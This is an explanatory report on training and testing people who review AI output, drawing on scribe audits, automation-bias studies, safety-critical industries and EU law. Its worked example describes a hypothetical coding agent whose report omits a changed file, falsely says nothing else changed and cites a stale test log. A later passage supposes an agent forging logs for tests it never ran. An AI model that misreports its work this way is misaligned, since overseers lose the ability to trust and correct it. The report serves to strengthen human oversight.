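Audits of AI scribes consistently find that omissions are common, but the share of errors that are omissions varies widely between audits. Biro (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, tested two commercial scribes on scripts based on 11 real consultations. Medical residents read the physician's part aloud, then checked the 44 resulting notes and found 127 errors in 31 of them. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

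Fox and colleagues compared their results with Biro's, with the physicians' own ratings at the University of California, Davis, and with two other audits. In one, Anderson and colleagues (2025) tested five scribe platforms on simulated consultations. In the other, Kernberg and colleagues (2024) gave transcripts to ChatGPT-4, which is not a dedicated scribe.

| Audit | Omissions as a share of errors | Share of notes with an omission |
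|---|---|---|
| Kernberg and colleagues | 86.3% | – |
| Biro, product A | 83% | – |
| Anderson and colleagues | 76.3% | – |
| Biro, product B | 54% | – |
| Fox and colleagues | 23.1% | 15.4% |
| Taylor | – | 18% |

The two columns measure different things. Omissions make up a smaller share of errors when auditors find more errors of other kinds, even if the scribe leaves out just as much. Other kinds of error do not affect the share of notes with an omission, and the two audits that report this share found similar figures. This is reassuring but could be partly luck, because their methods were very different. Taylor's physicians counted as an omission anything they would have included, whereas Fox and colleagues used AI models to look for errors and then to challenge each one.

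The 23.1% is low partly because of how those AI models screened errors. One model proposed thousands of possible errors. Two models from different companies then had to reject any candidate they could justify rejecting, and a third settled disagreements. After this screening, 24.6% of the candidates from searches for invented content remained, compared with 6.1% of those from the search for omissions. A model can check whether a supposedly invented fact appears in the transcript, but it has to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. The models could also reject an omission if the fact appeared anywhere else in the note, which was the reason for 10 of the 40 rejections Fox and colleagues examined.

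To measure the effect of strictness, Fox and colleagues had one of the models review 1,295 of the candidates again under a lenient instruction. The model upheld 79.0% of them, up from 9.3% under the strict instruction, and the share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Anyone comparing two vendors' error rates therefore needs to know what each vendor counted as an error.

But strictness doesn't fully explain the disagreement about omissions. Across the four standards that Fox and colleagues compared, the omission share ranged only from 22.3% to 33.9%, well below the 54% to 86% in the other audits. What the auditors looked for probably matters too. Fox and colleagues ran separate searches for many kinds of error, including wrong doses and invented examinations, and omissions were only 31.1% of the candidate errors in the sample before any strict review. The scribes they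 studied also had no patient records and often invented names, sexes and dates, which added to the count of other errors. Excluding those inventions would raise the omission share to about 30%.

Products also differ. Biro's two products were 29 percentage points apart even though the same team classified the errors. In the larger audit, one scribe accounted for an entire group of 53 findings in which the note omitted the clinician's stated diagnosis.

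Two clinicians checked samples of the findings that survived the strict review. One upheld 20 of 21 and the other 12 of 12. But they also judged all 13 rejected candidates they saw to be genuine, nine in one sample and four in the other. The strict count is therefore probably too low, and human auditors would likely find more errors of every kind, including omissions.

Gaps are common in other kinds of medical draft too. Kahl and colleagues received written comments on 147 chart summaries, which mentioned missing information 46 times, technical limits such as the cap on text length 27 times, and hallucinations only 5 times. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports on a Dartmouth study of 146,000 conversations between patients and physicians, in which AI-drafted replies frequently skipped follow-up questions. A reviewer reading such a reply may find every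 statement acceptable and not notice that nobody has asked the patient how long the pain has lasted.

### Whether gaps are harder to see than false statements

Biro argues that omissions may be the hardest errors for clinicians to identify. A clinician has to recall the visit to notice an omission, but can recognise a false statement when reading it. Recall also becomes harder if the clinician sees several more patients before reviewing the note. Kahl and colleagues also state that missing information is harder to detect than hallucinations. Both views fit the laboratory research, but neither study measured how many errors of each kind reviewers missed.

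Another 2025 experiment by Joshua Biro and colleagues did measure this. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed and edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, four of which had faulty drafts. Two of the faulty drafts contained false or outdated statements. One misspelled a medicine's name, and the other gave the outdated vaccination guidance mentioned earlier. The other two drafts failed to mention an emergency. In one case, the patient had signs of a possible blood clot. In the other, a child had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and the draft offered general advice about stomach viruses.

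Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each of the four errors, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Only one physician corrected all four. Medical Economics reports that 90% said afterwards that they trusted the AI's performance.

The physicians missed the gaps about as often as the false statements. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that they caught about a quarter to a third of each, whereas AI models used as judges detect altered content much better than omissions. The experiment is too small to show that the two are equally hard for people, though. Five of the 20 physicians (25%) caught the ketoacidosis error, but with so few physicians the true rate could plausibly be anywhere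 from 11% to 47%. There were also only two drafts of each type, so the result depends on how conspicuous one misspelling was.

The physicians' task also differed from checking a scribe's note. The patient's message was available to them, so they could find the warning signs by reading it, without having to remember a conversation. They needed the medical knowledge to see that those signs called for urgent care, and the attention to apply it. Biro's argument about recall could still be right for scribes, because a clinician who signs a scribe's note from memory does have to remember the conversation.

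It's also possible that many of the physicians read too little for the difference to show. Someone who glances at a draft and sends it will miss both a misspelled medicine and a missing warning. The difference might appear only among reviewers who read every draft closely. The fault-tree experiment suggests it would appear among them, since the students' only task was to study the diagram.

Fox and colleagues collected a few other results on how well people find errors. Clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions (Bedi and colleagues, 2026). Twelve radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of missing words, with an average of 61.8% (Shen and colleagues, 2026). Missing words are easier to notice than missing facts, because a missing word can leave a sentence that makes no sense, whereas a note without the patient's allergy still reads normally. For false statements,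 two physicians who judged whether clinical notes contained an error were right 81% and 69% of the time. These figures are shares of correct decisions, so they can't be compared with the catch rates for omissions.

The available evidence therefore doesn't establish that gaps are always harder for people to see. It gives trainers good reason to teach reviewers to look for gaps, but no reason to assume that reviewers already catch false statements. Most of the physicians in Biro's experiment also missed the misspelled medicine and the outdated vaccination guidance, and practice at finding gaps might not have helped them catch either error.

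## Defining the competence a reviewer needs: models from aviation, nuclear power, rail and auditing

The physicians in Joshua Biro's experiment on patient messages were all qualified to treat patients, yet most of them failed to deal adequately with each faulty draft. A medical licence does not show that its holder can check an AI draft. Airlines, nuclear plants and railways test people on the specific skills their job requires. Each uses a competence framework, a written statement of what a person in the job must be able to do, how they learn it, how an assessor tests them and how often.

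Building a framework usually takes seven steps. The employer analyses the task, describes the behaviours that show someone can do it, sets a standard for each behaviour, trains people, assesses them, authorises those who pass and reassesses them later.

### From a task to behaviours an assessor can see

The nuclear industry has an explicit method for the early steps, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls the systematic approach to training and describes in *Nuclear Power Plant Personnel Training and its Evaluation* (1996). Analysts list the tasks in a job, often by interviewing and watching the people who do it. They then commonly rate each task for difficulty, importance and frequency. A difficult and important task that seldom arises gets the most practice, because people will not stay good at it just by doing their jobs. An easy everyday task may need no formal training.

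Applying the same ratings would change how most people train reviewers of coding agents. The command `git status` only displays the state of a project, and a reviewer may see it dozens of times a day. A `git reset --hard` that would discard a week's work is rare and can do lasting damage. A course built from a random sample of real requests would spend nearly all its time on commands like `git status`.

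The next step is to describe good performance in terms an assessor can observe. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation standards, does this in its *Procedures for Air Navigation Services – Training*. It divides a pilot's work into competencies, such as workload management and situation awareness, and lists observable behaviours under each. One behaviour under situation awareness is checking information for gross errors. An examiner in a flight simulator can see whether a pilot makes this check, but not whether the pilot is "vigilant".

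A framework for reviewers should describe actions an assessor can check, such as "opens the test log before accepting a claim that the tests passed", rather than qualities such as "vigilant" or "is careful with AI output". But a reviewer can learn to open every log without reading any of them, so the framework also has to test the reviewer's decisions.

A reviewer's job most resembles that of the monitoring pilot. On an airliner, one pilot flies while the other monitors, and US airline rules require any pilot who is at the controls but not flying to monitor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advises airlines on this in *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017). The monitoring pilot compares what the aircraft is doing with what it should be doing, calls out any deviation and intervenes if necessary. The pilot must therefore know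 the intended flight path beforehand. Likewise, a reviewer must work out what a sound report would contain to have something to compare the agent's report with.

The Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014) also advises crews to do their other work when they would have plenty of time to recover from a deviation, and to monitor most closely when they would not, such as near the ground. By the same reasoning, a reviewer would look most closely at commands that nobody can undo.

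A standard then states how well the person must perform and under what conditions. In *Developing and Maintaining Staff Competence*, the UK's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), defines competence as the ability to perform activities to a recognised standard on a regular basis, so a single good performance is not enough. The conditions matter just as much, because passing a test that allows half an hour per report is little evidence of how reviewers will do the job when they have two minutes.

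### Testing, authorising and retesting

In 1987, US nuclear regulators revised their rules for reactor operators, 10 CFR Part 55, to define acceptable training by five elements: analysis of the job, learning objectives based on that analysis, training based on the objectives, evaluation of the trainees, and revision of the training according to how graduates perform at work. The last element is easy to neglect. If reviewers of AI output pass a course and then approve reports that lack logs, their employer should look for faults in the course as well as in the reviewers' work.

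Under the same rules, a licensed operator had to pass an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination in each requalification programme, which could last no more than 24 months. To stay active, an operator also had to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who fell short had to spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before resuming the job alone.

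Here is how the four industries handle reassessment:

| Post | Reassessment | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| US reactor operator (1987 rules) | Operating test every year, and a written examination at least every two years | The regulator may require further training, and proof of it, before the operator returns to licensed duties |
| US airline captain | Flight check every 12 months, and a further check or approved simulator training every 6 months | The captain may not fly for the airline until he or she passes a check |
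| UK railway worker in a safety-related job | Monitoring and reassessment at intervals the employer sets according to risk | The employer follows its own procedure for substandard performance |
| Partner in an audit firm | The firm inspects at least one of the partner's completed audits in each cycle, whose length it chooses | The firm looks for the cause and remedies it, and may have to correct the audit |

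Under the rail guidance, employers should run a competence management system based on fifteen principles, from identifying risky activities to auditing the system itself. The guidance does not set one interval for everyone, because a signaller and a track worker face different risks. Two of the principles are easy to overlook in an office: managers need to keep up their own competence, and somebody has to keep records of who is competent to do what. To authorise reviewers by this standard, a company must be able to list which employees may approve an agent's changes to its customer database.

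Pilots and reactor operators take their most important tests in simulators because real emergencies are too rare to test them. Rail companies and audit firms rely more on examining real work. Reviewers of AI output need both kinds of assessment. Their ordinary decisions show how they behave under a normal workload, but a week's queue may contain too few faulty items to reveal a low catch rate.

Experts and regulators set these rules by agreement rather than by experiment. Airlines and nuclear plants also owe their safety records to better equipment, procedures and accident investigation, so nobody can tell from those records how much retesting contributed. The retesting intervals are partly convention too, and it would be a mistake to adopt six months or two years for AI reviewers just because another industry uses it. There are good reasons, however, to copy the rule that a person who fails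 can no longer work unsupervised.

### How auditors decide whether evidence is enough

Auditing standards are more useful on missing evidence than those from aviation or nuclear power, because auditors have to decide whether a claim has enough support, while pilots and reactor operators mostly watch for things going wrong. Under ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence, an auditor needs evidence that is both sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and appropriateness is its quality, meaning its relevance to the claim and its reliability.

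More evidence does not necessarily make up for poor evidence. Ten screenshots of the same passing test do not support a claim about code the test never ran.

The standard also gives rules of thumb about reliability. Evidence from an independent source is usually stronger than evidence from the company under audit, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is stronger than evidence that arrives through someone else. For a coding agent's claim that all tests passed, this suggests an order:

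- The agent's own statement is the weakest support.
- A log that the agent attaches is better, but the agent may have run the tests on an earlier version or produced the log without running them.
- A log from a separate server that runs the tests automatically is stronger still, provided the agent cannot alter it.
- A test run that the reviewer starts on the final version is usually the strongest.

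Auditors have a technique for finding what is missing. If a company has left unpaid bills out of its accounts, an auditor who checks each recorded debt will find that they are all real but won't discover the missing bills. Auditors therefore also take payments the company made after the end of the year, identify which were for debts it already owed at that date, and look for each of those debts in the accounts.

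A reviewer can do the same with an agent's summary. Checking each listed change against the code shows whether the agent made it. To find a change that the agent left out, the reviewer has to start from the version-control system's record of changed files and look for each file in the summary.

International auditing standards also require professional scepticism, which includes a questioning mind and a critical assessment of evidence. The 2020 revision of ISA 220, on managing the quality of an audit, lists automation bias among the tendencies that can impair an auditor's judgement. Scepticism is as hard to observe as vigilance, but the documentation standard, ISA 230, makes some of its results visible. An experienced auditor with no connection to the audit should be able to understand from the file what the auditor did, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. If a reviewer of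 AI output records only "approved", others can't assess the review in this way.

Written standards do not guarantee that people follow them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator, found that firms had not obtained sufficient appropriate evidence for their opinions in about 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023. It chooses many audits because they look risky, so the share among all audits is probably lower. Still, the auditors were trained professionals who knew that an inspector might examine their work.

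### Patriot and Aegis

What people learn in training also depends on what their organisation wants from them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both detect and track aircraft and missiles, and can work at several levels of automation. At the highest level, either can fire without human input unless somebody halts it.

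In 2002, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile system, partly because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics of the training said it consisted of "rote drills" and neglected judgement. Crews also had reason to trust Patriot because it had performed well in the 1991 Gulf War. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died.

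In some of these incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and required human approval, but the operator approved the engagement of a wrongly identified target, which was a commission error.

The Navy gave people a larger role. Several qualified sailors help identify a radar track, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from enemy might be malfunctioning. But in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a descending military aircraft.

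Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's doctrine, training and procedures can build in a bias towards the machine or towards the human, and that neither bias prevents every accident. The comparison only partly supports this. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence department, attributed the Patriot incidents to a series of failures that included displays and software as well as procedures. The two services also faced different threats, and nobody has compared how often their crews make errors. The Navy manual appeared three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it is poor evidence of what that crew had learned.

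The Patriot cases are still a useful warning for anyone who trains reviewers. If an employer teaches people to question an agent's requests but then praises them for clearing the queue quickly, they will probably learn more from the praise than from the training. Kahn and colleagues recommend standards for what users must understand about a system, with qualification and requalification where the technology requires it.

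### Why seniority cannot replace a test

Choosing reviewers by seniority alone, as many organisations would, carries a risk shown by an experiment in mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each image came with a suggested grade, presented as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

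| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still gave the wrong grade more than half the time. When the suggestion was right, the three groups performed almost identically, so a manager who watched them work with a reliable system could not have told how differently they would respond to its mistakes.

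The size of the fall is uncertain because the very experienced group had only five radiologists, and the radiologists did not also grade the images without suggestions. Correct suggestions may have raised the 82.3% above what these radiologists could do alone, in which case the wrong ones did less harm than the gap implies. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers the evidence that reliance on AI impairs doctors' performance too limited to establish how large or lasting the effect is. Whatever the exact figure, some senior people resist wrong advice and others do not, and an employer can tell them apart only by testing them on cases that include wrong advice.

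Skills can also decline after someone has qualified. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopies, or bowel examinations, that doctors performed without AI before and after it became routine in their clinics. The share of examinations in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. AI was not necessarily the cause, since the patients or the workload may have changed. The result is still a reason to include some unaided work when retesting reviewers. A programmer who now reads code only through an agent's summaries may gradually lose the ability to check them.

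### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for the people who oversee AI. It distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems or have them developed, from deployers, the organisations that use them. Three of its articles concern reviewers' competence, but only Article 4 applies so far.

Article 4 covers AI literacy and is not limited to high-risk systems. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this duty from 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. An employer can therefore comply without testing anyone.

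Article 26 is more demanding but covers only high-risk systems, such as many of those used in recruitment, credit decisions and medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. A trained reviewer who can recognise a faulty output but has no authority to reject it therefore does not meet the requirement.

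Article 14 concerns the design of the same systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the version in force after the 2026 amendment, which left this article unchanged. Providers must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can, as appropriate:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
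- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Lawmakers have postponed the duties in Articles 14 and 26 from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Most systems on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law protects people well enough to replace some of the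 Act's requirements, which could include Article 14.

Neither article sets a pass mark or an interval for retesting. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias falls on the provider, but the bias arises in the deployer's workplace, where the provider controls neither the workload nor the choice of staff. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that bias affected a decision would often require a regulator to know the right decision, and in many cases nobody does. Seeded cases avoid this difficulty because the employer knows the right answer in advance.

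*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes regulators' dilemma between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments with real overseers, which take far more resources. A technical standard could help by specifying which tests are good enough. The European standard is still a draft, and DIN, the German standards institute, published its edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for comment in August 2026. Its contents list includes clauses on testing for automation bias, on overload and on training material. The only clause with reviewer competency in its title is in the part on remote biometric identification. According to DIN, the standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

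ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), which reached the draft stage in November 2025, offers broader advice for all types of organisation. It contains guidance rather than requirements, and for now an employer who wants a pass mark for reviewers will have to set one.

### An illustrative framework for a reviewer of AI agents

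The framework below is an illustration that no regulator has approved and nobody has tested. It is for a person who approves coding agents' commands and work reports in a company where a bad command could destroy customer data. The pass marks are examples that an employer would need to adjust to the harm a mistake could do.

| What the reviewer does | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Writes an expected-evidence list, a list of what must be present if the output is sound, before reading the output | Ten task descriptions without the agent's reports; experts have marked the essential evidence for each | Lists at least 90% of the essential items |
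| Notices missing evidence | 40 work reports, of which 20 lack an essential item, such as a test log | Stops at least 16 of the 20 incomplete reports and at most 2 of the 20 complete ones |
| Finds out what a command would change before approving it | 20 commands in a practice copy of a project, of which 10 would destroy data or unsaved work | Stops all 10 destructive commands and at most 2 of the harmless ones |
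| Checks an agent's conclusion against the original material | 30 explanations of software faults, of which 10 are wrong, with the error records available | Stops at least 8 of the 10 wrong explanations and at most 2 of the 20 right ones |
| Keeps up scrutiny through a long queue | 300 requests at the normal working pace, with 10 faulty ones in the first hundred and 10 in the last hundred | Stops at least 8 of the 10 in each group and at most 5% of the sound requests |
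| Explains a rejection or query clearly | Ten of the reviewer's written queries from the other tests | A colleague who sees only the query can tell what to supply in at least 9 cases |

The employer authorises a reviewer for particular agents and types of action. The reviewer retakes the tests with new cases every six months, after three months away from the work, and whenever the agent changes substantially. A reviewer who fails works under a qualified colleague until they pass.

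Every test that measures how many problems a reviewer catches also limits false alarms, so no one can pass by approving everything or rejecting everything. The pass mark for destructive commands is the strictest because one approval may be impossible to reverse. Ten cases cannot prove that a reviewer will always stop such commands. The later discussion of testing on the job covers how many cases a fair test needs.

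The separate tests also help a trainer find out why a reviewer is failing. A reviewer who cannot list the evidence a report should contain needs to be taught what to expect. One who writes a good list but still accepts incomplete reports is not checking for the evidence they know should be there. If a reviewer's catch rate drops only in the last hundred requests, the likely problem is approval fatigue, and a shorter queue may help more than another course.

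### Where the analogy with pilots and operators breaks down

An airline pilot qualifies on a type of aircraft that changes slowly, and takes further training when a new version differs significantly. An AI agent can change overnight without the reviewer doing anything. Kahn and colleagues describe the same problem with Tesla's driver-assistance software. An update may give drivers new capabilities with written notes but no examination. The December 2023 update, which changed the controls and warnings on two million cars, included no training or certification.

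A change of this kind can make a competent reviewer's knowledge outdated. If an agent stops attaching logs to short reports after an update, reviewers who passed last month's assessment will raise false alarms. The danger is greater if the new version starts producing convincing logs for tests it never ran, because the same reviewers will keep trusting the logs.

Annual retesting is too infrequent to keep up with AI updates, but full retesting after every update would take reviewers away from their work for much of the year. As a compromise, the employer can first give a few reviewers a short set of cases from the new version. If they do as well as before, the others can carry on without retesting. If they do worse, the employer can retrain everyone before the new version goes into general use, or keep the old version for high-stakes work.

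The faults of AI agents are also less well catalogued than those of reactors and aircraft. Nuclear engineers have analysed many kinds of accident in advance, and regulators and operators have shared reports of real failures for decades, so an instructor can choose simulator exercises from a long list. The record for coding agents is short. The collections by Zhong and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues are a good source of test cases, but each contains a few hundred reports from a few years in which the agents changed greatly.

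Passing the test therefore shows only that a reviewer can catch the kinds of fault its designers knew about. Employers can reduce this gap by adding cases from recent incidents, including their own, and by leaving some types of fault out of training, then testing whether reviewers catch them. A reactor operator who meets an unfamiliar fault can compare several independent instruments, but a reviewer often has only the agent's own account of what it did, unless the employer provides another source, such as a log that the agent cannot edit.

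## Teaching reviewers to check for what should be present

Trainers can teach reviewers to replace the general question "Is anything missing?" with specific ones, such as "Does a log show the tests passing on the final version?", and to write them before reading the AI system's output. Specific questions are easier to answer because the reviewer knows what to look for.

### The procedure

1. Read the task or request, but not the output. Write an expected-evidence list and mark the items that are essential.
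2. Turn each item into a question with a yes-or-no answer. "Is the testing adequate?" is too vague to be one of them.
3. Read the output and open each item. If the report mentions a log, the answer is still "no" until the reviewer has opened the log and seen what it covers.
4. Record what is absent and where you looked for it.
5. Accept the output if every essential item is there and supports it. Query it if somebody could supply what is missing. Reject it if the evidence contradicts an important claim, or if nobody can supply an essential item.

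The list comes first because people who have already read an incomplete account tend to think only of what it contains, as the students with the shortened fault tree did. Recording where they looked helps reviewers avoid reporting evidence as missing when it exists elsewhere, such as a log in another folder.

Reviewers who handle several hundred requests a day can't write a new list of what should be present for each one, but they can keep a standing list for each common type of task and add whatever a particular request requires.

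### A worked example

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges a customer twice for one purchase, and a programmer asks a coding agent to fix the bug. A reviewer who knows the shop's software writes six questions from the task description alone.

The agent then reports that the program was resending payments whenever the payment company was slow to answer. It has added a test for the fault and a check that recognises repeated payments. According to the report, all 212 tests pass and nothing else has changed.

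| Question written beforehand | What the reviewer finds | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does an error record show the fault happening? | A linked record shows two charges, 30 seconds apart, after a single click | Yes |
| Is there a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new? | The new test passes on both | No |
| Does a log show all the tests passing on the final version? | The log shows 212 passes, but on a version from before the agent's last two edits | No |
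| Does the report account for every changed file? | The version-control system lists four changed files and the report describes three. The fourth changes how long the program waits for the payment company | No |
| Does the fix also cover payments from the mobile app? | The code shows that it does | Yes |
| Can a customer still buy the same item twice on purpose? | No test covers this | No |

Someone who read only the report would probably have approved it, because the explanation is plausible, the fix suits it, and the report mentions tests. A reviewer would find the first two gaps only by opening the test and the log. The last gap could be the most expensive, because a check that blocks repeated payments might also block customers who mean to buy the same thing twice, and nothing in the report would prompt a reader to think of those customers.

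The reviewer sends a query, since the agent can supply everything that is missing. The reviewer asks for a test that fails on the old code, a full test run on the final version and a test of two deliberate purchases. The reviewer also asks the agent to explain or remove the change to the waiting time. The agent claimed that nothing else had changed, and this change shows that the claim is false, so the reviewer has reason to check the agent's other claims more carefully. The fix stays out of the live shop until the reviewer has opened the new evidence. If the test of deliberate purchases then fails, the reviewer rejects the fix.

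### Novices with an itemised tool

The closest direct test of this approach comes from medical publishing. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, studied 119 people, mostly physicians, who had never reviewed the manuscript of a randomised trial. The participants used COBPeer, an online tool based on the CONSORT guideline for what a report of a randomised trial should contain.

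COBPeer covers eight parts of the guideline and breaks each into bullet points listing exactly what authors should report. The reviewer answers yes or no to whether each item is there. The reviewer also compares the trial's primary outcome, the main result it set out to measure, with the one in a public register, because authors sometimes switch it. The tool then generates a report of what is missing.

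Before using the tool, the novices completed an online module that explained each item, had them assess two extracts from published trials, and gave detailed feedback on their answers. Each novice then reviewed one manuscript and was asked to spend no more than 30 minutes on it. Chauvin and colleagues compared the results with the journals' existing reviews of the same manuscripts, which had an average of 2.5 reviewers each. Pairs of experienced researchers decided which items were actually incomplete.

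The novices caught 86% of the incomplete items, while the journals' reviewers caught 20%. But the novices also wrongly flagged 39% of the complete items, compared with 23% for the reviewers. They caught 61% of switched outcomes, and the reviewers caught 11%.

The novices raised concerns more often, and they were also better at telling incomplete items from complete ones. The journals' reviewers raised concerns about 20% of the incomplete items and 23% of the complete ones, which is no better than chance. Their d′, a measure of how well they distinguished the two, was about −0.1, compared with about 1.3 for the novices. When switched outcomes are also counted, the average manuscript had 3.5 gaps. The novices found 3.0 of them and raised 2.0 false alarms, while the journals' reviewers found 0.7 and raised 1.1.

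Those false alarms would matter more where incomplete items are rarer. About 40% of the items in the study were incomplete, so roughly 60% of the novices' flags were right. If only 100 of 1,000 items were incomplete, novices flagging at the same rates would flag 86 of those and 351 of the 900 complete ones, and only about one flag in five would be right. An employer would have to decide whether finding 86 incomplete items justifies 351 unnecessary queries.

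Most of the false alarms came from a few items:

| What the manuscript should report | Novices' catch rate | Novices' false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of the trial | 89% | 5% |
| Method of generating the random sequence | 76% | 15% |
| Who knew which patients received which treatment | 57% | 24% |
| Numbers of participants at each stage | 92% | 79% |
| Harms | 97% | 92% |

On harms, the novices called nearly every manuscript incomplete, so their answers were almost useless. This is probably partly because the tool counted an item as incomplete if even one bullet point was missing, whereas the experts did so only if the gap was a real barrier to using the trial in a systematic review. Many of the false alarms may have correctly identified missing details that the experts considered unimportant. An expected-evidence list should therefore mark its essential items.

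The novices had already shown the same weakness in the training module. They correctly assessed every practice extract on trial registration, but only 41% of those on harms and 32% of those on participant numbers. The study didn't require them to reach a minimum score before reviewing manuscripts. Chauvin and colleagues expect that a pass mark would improve the results.

The study can't show how much of the gain came from the training. The novices had the module, the tool and a single narrow task, and they knew they were taking part in research. The journals' reviewers had many other things to assess, and nobody had specifically prompted them to check completeness. Some may have noticed a gap and not thought it worth mentioning. A clearer experiment would randomly assign people to the tool without the module, a plain list of items, or only an instruction to look for incomplete reporting.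 An employer who copies COBPeer should therefore copy all of it, since any part could be responsible for the gain.

### Why other reviewer training has achieved less

General training for reviewers has produced much smaller gains. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed a trial that randomly assigned 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal, to one of two kinds of training or to none. One trained group attended a full-day session on how to critically appraise clinical trials, according to *Appendix 2. General characteristics of the RCTs selected*, and the other taught themselves from a package.

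The researchers planted nine major and five minor errors in each of the three papers that reviewers assessed in the trial. Houghton (2022) reports in *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on academic publishing, that the reviewers found on average between 2.58 and 3.05 of the major errors, depending on the paper. These averages may understate the reviewers' ability, because some recommended rejection without listing every error.

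Both trained groups found more major errors than the untrained group soon after the training. The benefit was no longer apparent six months later, according to a summary on a website run by ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes openness in scientific publishing. A later analysis is slightly more favourable. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), a systematic review of ten trials, reports that the 418 reviewers who assessed the last of the three papers found an average of 3.25 errors with training and 2.7 without (the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.20 to 0.90). A small gain may have lasted, but trained reviewers still missed nearly two thirds of the major errors.

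In *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016) combined this trial with others and found that training had no effect on the quality of reviews. The evidence was weak because the trials disagreed with one another and many participants dropped out. Of the 150 reviewers assigned to groups in one trial, only 22 could be analysed.

Several differences help explain why COBPeer looks so much better. The BMJ's reviewers had to find whatever was wrong with a paper and remember their training while they read, whereas COBPeer's novices had each question in front of them. Most of the training trials also measured editors' ratings of the reviews on a five-point scale, and a rating might barely change if a reviewer found one more gap.

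Longer training alone does not seem to solve the problem. In *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, Houry, Green and Callaham (2012) described earlier training as "general and brief" and paired new reviewers with a senior colleague for their first three manuscripts. Bruce and colleagues included that trial in their analysis and still found no benefit in the pooled result.

A checklist is not enough either if reviewers can ignore it. Cochrane found two trials in which journals emailed reviewers to remind them to check the items on a reporting checklist. The share of items adequately reported in the manuscripts rose by only two percentage points, which could be due to chance. In two other trials, at a single Spanish journal, using a checklist had no clear effect on the final manuscripts. These outcomes also depend on whether authors and editors act on reviewers' comments,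 so some reviewers may have noticed missing information that was never added.

The randomised trials are stronger evidence than COBPeer's comparison with old reviews, and a fairer comparison would probably shrink the gap between 86% and 20%. Still, the studies together suggest that a course in critical reading will help reviewers less than questions they must answer during each review.

### What helps AI models find gaps

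Experiments on AI models can separate the parts of the procedure that COBPeer tested together. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues studied AI judges, models that check a clinical note for problems by comparing it with the consultation transcript. The researchers work for Composo, which builds AI evaluation tools, and they designed one of the methods they recommend.

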